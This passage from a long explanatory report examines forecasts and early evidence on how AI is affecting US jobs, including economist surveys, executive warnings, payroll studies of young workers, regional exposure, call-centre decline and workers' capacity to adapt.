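Labour force participation, the share of adults in work or looking for it, was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025. The economists expected it to fall only to 59.3 per cent by 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly (a chart in the study shows 59.1). They often pointed out that earlier technologies such as electricity had taken decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and computer chips.

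#### How much of the decline is due to AI

Participation falls in every scenario, partly because the population is ageing. To separate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid and slow scenarios in 2050 and multiplied the difference by the current adult population:

59.2 − 55.0 = 4.2 percentage points

0.042 × 270 million = about 11 million people

They rounded this to 10 million lost jobs. Using the whole fall from today's 62 per cent would give about 19 million, but that would attribute the part of the fall caused by ageing to AI.

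The slow scenario is an imperfect baseline because it also includes some AI progress. The Congressional Budget Office expects labour force participation of about 62.2 per cent in 2050, three percentage points above the economists' forecast for the slow scenario. The 10 million figure is too low if the economists expected even slow AI progress to push some people out of work, but it may not be if they were just more pessimistic about ageing.

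The median of 55 per cent also depends on how the researchers weighted the answers. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the full group invited, so the researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups. The unweighted median would have been 58 per cent. The difference is well within the economists' own uncertainty, but it is a reason not to treat the figure as precise.

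#### How wide the ranges were

Economists also gave a low and a high figure for each outcome, which they thought had a 10 per cent chance of falling below the low figure and a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the high one. Under rapid progress, the median low and high figures for growth in the period to 2030 were 1.2 and 5.5 per cent. For participation in 2030 they were 54.7 and 62.3 per cent, a gap equal to about 21 million people. For participation in 2050 the range was wider, from 45.5 to 61 per cent.

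These ranges are wide enough that a single outcome could fit several scenarios. Participation of 61 per cent in 2030, for example, would match the median forecast with no scenario assumed, but would also fall within the range for rapid progress. That figure alone would not show whether the economists had been right about AI's effects.

#### What the economists disagreed about

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found the reverse. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 16.1 per cent of the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, compared with 0.3 per cent for disagreement about which scenario was likely. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

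The contrast was greater for participation in 2050, at 39.7 per cent compared with 0.2 per cent. Two economists who both assumed rapid progress could therefore disagree widely about how many people would be working.

Some of this may still be disagreement about AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have imagined AI that barely met the description and another something far more powerful. Each scenario also combines software with robots, and the two might not improve at the same pace. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

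The survey also asked which occupations would grow by 2030. Economists were most optimistic about care workers and health professionals and most pessimistic about clerks and machine operators. Their answers were unrelated to Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. The two methods measure different things, but anyone using them to choose a career would reach conflicting conclusions.

#### A second panel

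A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey. The panel included different people, so this does not prove that economists had changed their minds. Its economic forecasts were almost the same as the main survey's, with a median forecast of 59.7 per cent participation in 2030 under rapid progress.

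### Shorter surveys and official projections

In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of leading economists whether AI would cause a "substantial increase" in unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that, weighted by confidence, almost two thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 per cent agreed. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of many highly skilled workers. The question did not define "substantial", so even after ten years the panel could disagree about whether its forecast had been right.

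Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search website, sponsored a survey of 120 economists and other experts in July. On average, they expected unemployment of about 4.4 per cent at the end of 2026 and in June 2027. The November rate was 4.0 per cent, already well below their forecast. Of those surveyed, 52 per cent expected AI to reduce employment at least slightly over the next year, 35 per cent expected a net gain, and 13 per cent expected no effect.

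Software development was near the top of the panel's lists of both the largest job losses and the largest job gains from AI. Even over one year, the experts disagreed about whether AI would add or cut jobs in the occupation where people use it most. They agreed more about pay, with 57 per cent expecting AI to put downward pressure on graduates' wages.

#### The Bureau's projections to 2034

In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected employment growth for every occupation from 2024 to 2034. Anthropic compared these projections with its observed exposure scores and found that projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure. On this pattern, an occupation as exposed as programming, at 75 per cent, would grow 4.5 points less over ten years than one with no exposure, which would be a very gradual change.

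Anthropic regards the link as some support for its measure. But two forecasts can agree and both be wrong, and the Bureau's projections had no link with Eloundou and colleagues' scores alone. The Bureau also gives a single number for each occupation, without a range. Between 1988 and 2000 it failed to predict the decline of most occupations that shrank and tended to underestimate changes, so its figures are weak evidence that AI's effects will be mild.

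### Executives and public warnings

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told the news website Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. He said this could happen within one to five years, so by May 2030 at the latest. The American labour force is about 170 million, so unemployment of 10 per cent would mean 17 million people out of work, about 10 million more than in November 2026.

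Amodei's forecast is far above what economists expected even if AI progress was rapid. When they assumed no particular scenario, their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 5 per cent, and their combined forecasts had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A rate of 10 per cent would be about two standard deviations above the median, so they thought it unlikely but not impossible. Amodei gave no probability, so it is unclear how much he disagrees with them.

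Other executives have made vaguer forecasts. Almost every useful machine has eliminated jobs, so it is not very specific to say that AI "will eliminate jobs", as Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, did.

In July 2026 more than 200 technology experts and economists, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement from a group called We Must Act Now. They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, and listed "large-scale job displacement" among the risks. China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026) also quotes Acemoglu, who said it would be "really disruptive" if AI did in a shorter period what robots had done to manufacturing. His remark is consistent with his low productivity forecast, since a technology can displace many workers without making the economy much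 richer.

### Which forecasts can be checked

| Forecast | Deadline | Measurable effect on jobs? | Uncertainty | Has AI overtaken its assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | None | No | High and low versions | Yes |
| Acemoglu | 2034 | No, only productivity and GDP | No probabilities | Yes, for cost savings |
| Karger and colleagues | 2030 and 2050 | Yes | 80 per cent ranges | Only the slow scenario, and not for robots |
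| Clark Center | 2036 | No, "substantial" is undefined | Share of economists who were unsure | None stated |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | June 2027 | Only the direction | Spread of answers | None stated |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2034 | Yes, by occupation | None | Unclear |
| Amodei | May 2030 | Yes | A range without a probability | No |
| We Must Act Now | 2036 | No | "May" and "could" | No |

By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. This progress already matched or exceeded the slow scenario for 2030 in software and research. Robots and driverless cars had advanced much less. The economists who thought slow progress was most likely had underestimated AI's ability to do mental work.

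Amodei has so far been closer than economists on how fast AI would improve, but that does not make the economists' employment forecasts wrong. Unemployment was lower in November 2026 than a year earlier. The forecasts that assume rapid progress have become more relevant, and economists were least certain about these.

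## What labour data show about AI so far

By the end of November 2026, ChatGPT had been available for four years. If AI had already put many millions of Americans out of work, the loss would show in the official employment figures, and it does not. The table uses figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
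| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| People in work | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Labour force participation | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |

Unemployment fell even though slightly fewer people had jobs, because the labour force shrank by about a million. The low unemployment rate is therefore less reassuring, since the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce labour force participation more than it raised unemployment. But participation changed little between January and November, while AI improved rapidly, and an ageing population would have lowered participation anyway.

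Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), which linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Average hourly pay was 3.0 per cent higher than a year earlier.

Other hiring figures were steadier. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports that employers hired 5.4 million people that month, compared with 5.1 million a year earlier in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025). *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that layoffs were near a historic low, at 1 per cent of jobs a month. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business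 services, both among the industries most exposed to AI. But these increases cover only one month, and employment in financial activities was still 129,000 below its May 2025 peak.

### What national totals can hide

Suppose AI had prevented employers from creating 600,000 jobs for young people, and that all of those people were looking for work. The labour force is about 170.5 million, so the effect on the unemployment rate would be:

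0.6 million ÷ 170.5 million = 0.35 percentage points

The figures rule out mass unemployment, but they are compatible with AI having eliminated no jobs or several hundred thousand. Unemployment fell by more than that in the past year for other reasons, so nobody could identify an effect of that size from the national rate.

A survey of workers gives another rough estimate. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned YouGov to survey 1,250 American workers in summer 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while 6 per cent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI. Three per cent of all American workers would be about 5 million people, but the estimate rests on fewer than 40 answers. Workers may also not know why they lost a job, and someone an employer never hired cannot report losing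 one.

### Comparing exposed jobs with others

Economists can better estimate AI's effect by checking whether occupations exposed to it have done worse than others. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff did this using the company's measure of how people use Claude at work. They found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. In July 2026, McCrory repeated the comparison with newer official data and got the same result.

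Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits from a finding of little harm, although this finding contradicts its own chief executive's warnings. A bigger problem is that official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a comparison of this kind leaves out graduates who have never worked, whom a hiring freeze would hurt most.

#### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, which also forecast the effects of the 2025 tariffs, measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. It used a dissimilarity index:

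D = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share of employment now − share at the start|

The index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix of jobs. If clerks fall from 20 to 17 per cent of employment and carers rise from 10 to 13 per cent, with no other changes, the index is 3 per cent.

In October 2025 the Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster, by about one percentage point, since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet was spreading. The faster change had also begun before ChatGPT's release. The Guardian, quoted in Language Log's *AI: Not taking jobs yet?* (2025), reported that the jobs of recent graduates had begun to differ from those of graduates aged 25 to 34. This could be an effect of AI or of a slower job market.

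The index would miss some effects of AI. If firms replaced junior programmers with senior ones, the number of programmers would stay the same and so would the index.

#### Danish workers

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had better data on who was using AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. They then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after chatbots arrived.

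"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found no effect on earnings or hours. A later version of the study ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent after two years. Chatbot users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working time, so a large effect on pay or employment would have been surprising.

This is strong evidence about early chatbots but weaker evidence about the AI agents of 2026. The results are also averages over all ages, and a comparison of users with non-users misses any change that affects both. If a company hires fewer trainees because its experienced staff now use AI, existing workers may not lose pay or hours, whether or not they use AI themselves.

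### The dispute over young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, provides the best evidence that AI has reduced employment for some people. It uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, which runs payrolls for about one in six American workers. The paper groups occupations by their exposure to AI and compares employment among workers of different ages up to June 2026.

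Labour data so far show no sign that AI has caused widespread displacement across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19 per cent figure measures the exposed group's employment relative to the less exposed group's, so it does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job. Suppose both groups started with 100,000 jobs and the less exposed group grew to 110,000. A 19 per cent gap would then leave the exposed group with about 89,000 jobs, a fall of 11 per cent. If the less exposed group grew fast enough, the same gap could arise without any fall in the exposed group's employment.

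Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 13 per cent when they first reported it in August 2025, and at 16 per cent that November. The figures may not be exactly comparable, because the researchers revised the paper, but they report that the gap has widened steadily.

#### Was it AI?

The timing is the main reason for doubt. In 2021 and early 2022, American firms, especially technology companies, were hiring exceptionally fast. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh* (Scherer, 2026) points out that employment of the youngest software developers also began to fall sharply in 2022, before ChatGPT was available.

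The Stanford lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a related study with the same problem. Tucker found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Few companies could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within weeks, so an immediate fall suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. In the adjusted data, some of the trends may have started before the release.

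Brynjolfsson and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In the November 2025 version, they compared young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. If higher interest rates make a software company cut hiring by a tenth for both kinds of job, the comparison is unaffected. The gap also remained when they left out technology companies, and when they left out jobs that people can do remotely. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work, rather than those where AI mostly assists them.

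This makes a general slump in technology an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. Interest rates could still have affected mainly beginners, though. A firm short of money may stop recruiting trainee programmers, who take a year to become useful, while still replacing receptionists when they leave. McCrory notes that since 2022 the US job market has cooled more than at any other recorded time outside a recession, with few layoffs and little hiring. Such a market makes it hard to find a first job, even though people who already have jobs are fairly safe.

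Still, the hiring boom ended four years ago, and the gap has widened since August 2025. AI probably explains some of that widening, though nobody has measured how much.

#### Graduates without a rise in unemployment

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the same harm in the government's monthly household survey. They examined June to August 2026 because unemployment among new graduates is usually high in summer and firms might by then be using enough AI for an effect to appear. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree.

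Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to either comparison group. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in 2026 in occupations that allow remote work.

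Both studies can be right, because someone who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop is still employed. The unemployment rate does not rise, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues count one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation. The young women who could no longer become telephone operators in the 1920s also mostly found other jobs, some of which paid less. Fairlie and Wu also studied far fewer people than a payroll company's records cover, so they could have missed a modest increase in unemployment.

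#### Firms and the whole economy

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum compared firms instead of occupations. They used résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate AI into its work. After early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, but senior employment did not. The fall was mainly due to adopters hiring fewer juniors.

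This supports the Stanford result with different data, but it isn't an estimate of national job losses. Young people turned away by firms that adopt AI may find work at other companies, and firms that advertise for AI specialists may have been planning to cut junior hiring anyway. Comparing adopters with other firms can also understate job losses. French manufacturers that bought robots, for example, gained jobs while their competitors lost them.

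Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls the evidence inconclusive and says claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That is fair about the dispute over causes but too cautious about the gap, which several years of payroll records now support.

### Why jobs have held up

In a July 2026 essay, McCrory wrote that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his main reasons. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's O*NET database, and complex work still needs people to direct the software and catch its mistakes. People who know a subject well also get better results from Claude and recover more easily when it goes wrong.

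The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元, 2026) reports more of the essay's evidence. About a fifth of American firms were using AI, so most had not yet had the chance to replace anyone with it. Job advertisements for software engineers had been recovering since May 2025 and had risen faster than the average for other jobs.

McCrory's argument about expertise may also help explain the gap between young and experienced workers. If AI is most useful to people who can judge its output, a law firm gains more by giving it to an experienced lawyer than to a trainee, and it may need fewer trainees to draft documents. AI could then make expertise more valuable but harder for young people to acquire.

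Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) uses radiologists to make a similar argument. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was obvious AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet the United States has a shortage of radiologists and some hospitals have had backlogs of more than a month.

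Reading a scan is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists also check the patient's history, decide how urgent a problem is, explain the result to other doctors and sign the report. Suppose reading scans takes 40 per cent of their time and AI halves it. Each patient then takes 20 per cent less time, so a radiologist can see 25 per cent more patients:

1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25

If AI lets each radiologist read 25 per cent more scans, hospitals need fewer radiologists unless demand for scans also rises by at least 25 per cent. An ageing population has kept demand rising, which has helped radiologists. Workers in an industry whose customers already buy as much as they want would not get this help.

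Amodei suggested in May 2026 that when AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10 per cent and produce ten times as much. The same condition applies here, because employment will fall unless customers want roughly ten times as much. In June he again warned of lasting job losses.

The economist Luis Garicano, who wrote *Messy Jobs* (2026) with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, argues that many workers are protected because it is hard to separate one task from the rest of a job. He told Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, that translation work had not fallen, even though translation seemed like a solved problem. He also said that call centres had dismissed some agents but rehired others for different work.

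### How the dated forecasts are doing

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI will outperform radiologists, so stop training them | 2021, or 2026 | Failed as career advice |
| Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock: 2026 graduates could face their highest unemployment in years | Summer 2026 | Did not happen |
| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20 per cent in one to five years | May 2026 to May 2030 | Earliest date missed, latest still open |
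| Indeed Hiring Lab's panel: unemployment of about 4.4 per cent | December 2026 | Probably too high |
| McCrory: AI will not make unemployment noticeably higher within a year | July 2027 | On course |
| Karger and colleagues' economists: 5 per cent unemployment and 61.0 per cent participation | 2030 | Too early to judge |
| Acemoglu on productivity, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics on occupations | 2034 | Too early to judge |

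Hinton's forecast about the technology was much better than his advice about training. Fink said only that he was worried about what could happen, so the summer figures do not strictly refute him. But anyone who planned for a sudden rise in graduate unemployment would have been wrong.

The Indeed Hiring Lab panel's forecast has little to do with AI, but it shows how hard it can be to forecast even six months ahead. The most optimistic quarter of the panel expected unemployment to fall towards 4 per cent by the middle of 2027, and unemployment reached that level in November 2026. McCrory's forecast is on course, since unemployment was 4.2 per cent when he made it. But it would be difficult to prove wrong, because he could attribute a rise in unemployment to something other than AI.

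Data on labour force participation so far do little to settle which forecast is more accurate. Karger and colleagues' economists forecast the rate for 2030, both with no scenario assumed and with rapid AI progress. If participation had fallen in a straight line from early 2025 towards those forecasts, it would have reached about 62.1 per cent by November 2026 under the first and 61.6 per cent under the second. The actual rate was 61.8 per cent, between the two.

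### Why a small early effect says little about later ones

Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, divides experts on AI and jobs into groups that include the "alarmed", who expect AI to replace much white-collar labour over about a decade, and the "patient", who expect gradual change over several decades. Both groups could expect small effects by 2026, so finding small effects does little to show which is right.

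Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to unemployment in its first year of wide use. The effect could then either grow by the same amount each year or double each year.

| Year | Effect grows by 0.1 points a year | Effect doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The effects in the two cases are identical for the first two years and too small to detect in national statistics. By the sixth year, one is still modest, while the other amounts to more than 5 million extra people out of work.

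The effect could accelerate. McCrory said in September that the range of tasks AI models can complete on their own was doubling every four to seven months, according to Zhao Ying (赵颖, 2026) in the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. But firms first have to spend money reorganising their data and work, so the gains arrive late. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because measured productivity can dip before it rises.

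Employment may also change abruptly even if AI improves gradually. In a July talk, Luis Garicano discussed an "autonomy threshold", the point at which software can do the work without a person supervising it (outlined in Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026). If a program makes a serious mistake in one report out of 20, someone has to check them all. If serious mistakes occur in only one report out of 10,000, the employer may decide that checking costs more than the mistakes. The number of checkers could stay steady through years of improvement and then drop quickly.

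None of this shows that large losses are coming. Regulation, customers' preferences and the need for physical work could keep people in most jobs for a long time, and radiologists have done well over ten years in which software has improved. McCrory put a 12-month limit on his own assessment. He would look for two signs that it no longer held: unemployment starting to rise faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere, and expertise starting to matter less to the results people get from AI agents.

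## Whether AI job losses would resemble past shocks in place and speed

Chinese imports did the most harm in places that depended on a few kinds of factory, and many of the people who worked there were still worse off nearly twenty years later. AI mainly threatens office work, which exists almost everywhere but is most common in large cities, so different people would lose jobs and they would have different work available nearby.

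### Where the exposed jobs are

Forecasters have already been wrong once about which places are most at risk. In 2019 researchers at Brookings used the effects of computers and automation from 1980 to 2016 to estimate which of about 800 occupations were most at risk by 2030. According to AEI, they expected rural areas to suffer most, much as the Midwest and South had in the 1990s and early 2000s. But generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, turned out to be better at office work than manual work.

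Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* maps exposure to generative AI by place, using Eloundou and colleagues' scores. AI could change at least half the tasks of 43 per cent of workers in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, compared with 31 per cent in Las Vegas. The average is 35 per cent in metropolitan areas and 30 per cent elsewhere.

Another Brookings forecast had already pointed to large, high-tech cities such as San Jose and Seattle. It relied on work by Michael Webb, a Stanford doctoral student, who compared AI patents with job descriptions. Patents show what inventors are trying to make machines do, which was a better guide here than what machines had already done.

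Indeed Hiring Lab scored 386 metropolitan areas by the share of skills in a typical job advertisement that generative AI could transform. The average score was 44, with San Jose at 59, Seattle at 57 and the least exposed places at about 40. These gaps are small compared with those of the China shock. San Jose's score is only about one and a half times the lowest, whereas exposure to the China shock grew about twice as much in a commuting zone at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th.

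If job losses followed this pattern, few towns would lose a large share of their jobs at once. But displaced workers would have fewer unaffected places to move to, and economists would have fewer such places to use for comparison.

The places most exposed to AI could also change again. Chopra and colleagues found exposure in every state, but they left out robots, and better robots could threaten jobs in factory and warehouse towns.

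In March 2026 researchers at Tufts University forecast job losses from AI as well as exposure to it. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* forecasts that 9.3 million American jobs, or about 6 per cent, will be lost within two to five years. Washington, DC, would lose 11.3 per cent of its jobs, and university towns such as Durham, Boulder and Ithaca would also be among the worst affected.

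This forecast specifies places and a deadline, which few AI forecasts do. But its range is very wide, from 2.7 million to 19.5 million jobs lost, depending on how quickly employers adopt AI. It also covers only gross losses, because the researchers deliberately left out any jobs that AI might create.

### Large cities and call-centre towns

Past layoffs did more lasting harm in small places. The Kansas City Fed studied American counties with fewer than 50,000 people where an employer had announced at least 500 layoffs. Employment fell by 1.2 per cent in the following year and had not fully recovered after three years. In January 2026 the closure of a meatpacking plant in Lexington, Nebraska, affected more than 3,200 workers, or 23 per cent of the county's labour force, a larger share than any single employer could lay off in Chicago.

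Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, review other evidence that displaced workers fare better in cities. In Sweden, workers who lost their jobs in sparsely populated areas had much larger falls in earnings than similar workers in dense ones. In the United States, people whose firms closed found work more easily in larger labour markets, especially if they were graduates or had specialised skills.

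These studies mostly concern one firm closing while others keep hiring. If a bank in New York dismisses its payroll clerks, another company nearby may need some, but not if AI does its payroll too. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about job losses that affect many related occupations at once. A large city would still offer more kinds of work than a small town, but its advantage would shrink as AI spread to more kinds of work.

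Call centres are the nearest equivalent to the furniture factories that Chinese competition closed, because a client can cancel one contract and put a whole site out of work. New England Public Media's *AI could decimate Phoenix's white-collar job market* (2026) describes Phoenix as the call-centre capital of the United States, where customer service, data entry and payroll jobs have supported a large middle class. But Phoenix is a big city with other industries, so a smaller town with one call centre would more closely resemble the old factory towns.

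Jamaica may show how fast outsourced work can disappear. The Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reports that employment in the country's outsourcing industry fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000. American manufacturing employment took twelve years to fall by the same proportion after 1999. Industry leaders in Jamaica blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa. They need to attract clients, which gives them a reason to play down AI, but there is no direct evidence that AI caused the fall.

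Worldwide, the decline has been much slower. In October 2026 Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had been lower than a year earlier for eight quarters in a row, after no year-on-year fall in any quarter between 2009 and the start of this decline.

Rogelberg reported in Fortune earlier in 2026 that overseas call centres were still growing quickly (*The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). This growth could accompany job cuts in rich countries if companies are moving some of the work abroad. But Revelio Labs found that call-centre employment had stalled or fallen in middle-income countries too, while other office work there kept growing.

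Only 10.8 per cent of call-centre workers who changed jobs in those countries moved into better-paid work in technical support, customer success, software or data. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The telephone operators whom AT&T replaced in the 1920s fared similarly.

### How well exposed workers could adapt

Manning and Aguirre tried to measure how well workers in each occupation would cope if they lost their jobs. They used four indicators: savings, the share of workers aged 55 or over, the density of jobs where they live, and how similar their skills are to those other occupations require. They calculated how far each occupation was above or below average on each indicator, averaged the four results with equal weight, and ranked the occupations from 0 to 100. A score of 14 means the occupation's average worker is better placed than only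 14 per cent of American workers.

| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |

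Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million were in occupations with an above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce, were in occupations that ranked in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. Manning and colleagues found that about 86 per cent of these 6.1 million workers were women. The group's share of workers ranged from 2.4 to 6.9 per cent across metropolitan areas and was highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois.

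The figure of 6.1 million is less reliable than it looks. The three secretarial and clerical occupations at the top of the table account for about 5 million of it. Office clerks scored 22, just below the cut-off of 25. If they had scored 26, the total would have been 3.6 million. Another version of Manning and Aguirre's study, covering 300 occupations instead of 356, gives 3.3 million.

#### What the score leaves out

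The measure of transferable skills has a more serious weakness. For each occupation, Manning and Aguirre calculated:

T = sum of (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) ÷ sum of (jobs × (1 + growth))

The sums run over the occupations a worker might move to. "Similarity" measures how closely their skills match the worker's, and "growth" is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection to 2034. Suppose a clerk could move into an occupation with 3 million jobs and a similarity of 0.9, or one with 1 million jobs and a similarity of 0.5. With no growth, T is 3.2 ÷ 4, or 0.8. If AI halved the number of jobs in both occupations, T would still be 0.8, because the top and bottom of the fraction would both halve. T therefore measures how well a worker's skills fit other jobs, but not whether enough of those jobs exist.

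Evidence on the other indicators is also mixed. American workers aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Savings let people search for longer, but most studies find this does little to raise their pay in the next job. One study found graduates' wages fell by 20 per cent after a layoff, compared with 3 per cent for people who had not finished high school. Well-paid professionals may therefore cope with a job loss but still lose a large part of their income.

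The score also treats youth as an advantage, although the clearest sign of harm from AI so far is among workers aged 22 to 25. It measures how well workers would cope with losing a job, so it is of little use for assessing the harm to graduates who can't get hired.

Earlier office automation supports the concern about secretaries and clerks. Eliza Forsythe, an economist at the University of Illinois, told the New York Times that women with degrees gained most when computers replaced secretarial work. Women without degrees moved into shops, hospitality and health care, where many jobs were badly paid, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the article, *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office* (2026). Those changes were gradual enough for many younger women to go to college instead. Some of the careers they entered, such as accounting and human resources, are now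 exposed to AI.

### How fast employers are adopting AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent were using it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 per cent by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that use, as measured by the new question, rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026. If it kept rising at that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by about the end of 2029.

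AI use is more common among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI. Other sources give higher overall rates because they cover different businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses it covers paid for an AI product in September 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI.

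The table compares the spread of AI with earlier changes in the United States. The figures for AI come from a survey that Manning and Aguirre cite.

| | What changed | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Workers using one at work rose from about 25% to 50% (1984–97) | 13 |
| Industrial robots | Employers added about one per thousand workers (1990–2007) | 17 |
| Chinese imports | Annual value rose from $81 billion to $365 billion (1999–2010) | 11 |
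| AI | Workers using a language model rose from 30% to 38% (2024–25) | 1 |

Use of AI at work grew by about 8 percentage points in a year, while use of computers grew by about 2 points a year. But these figures count anyone who uses the technology at all, and executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Every Chinese chair that a shop sells is one that an American factory might have sold, but a company can pay for AI for years before changing how many people it employs.

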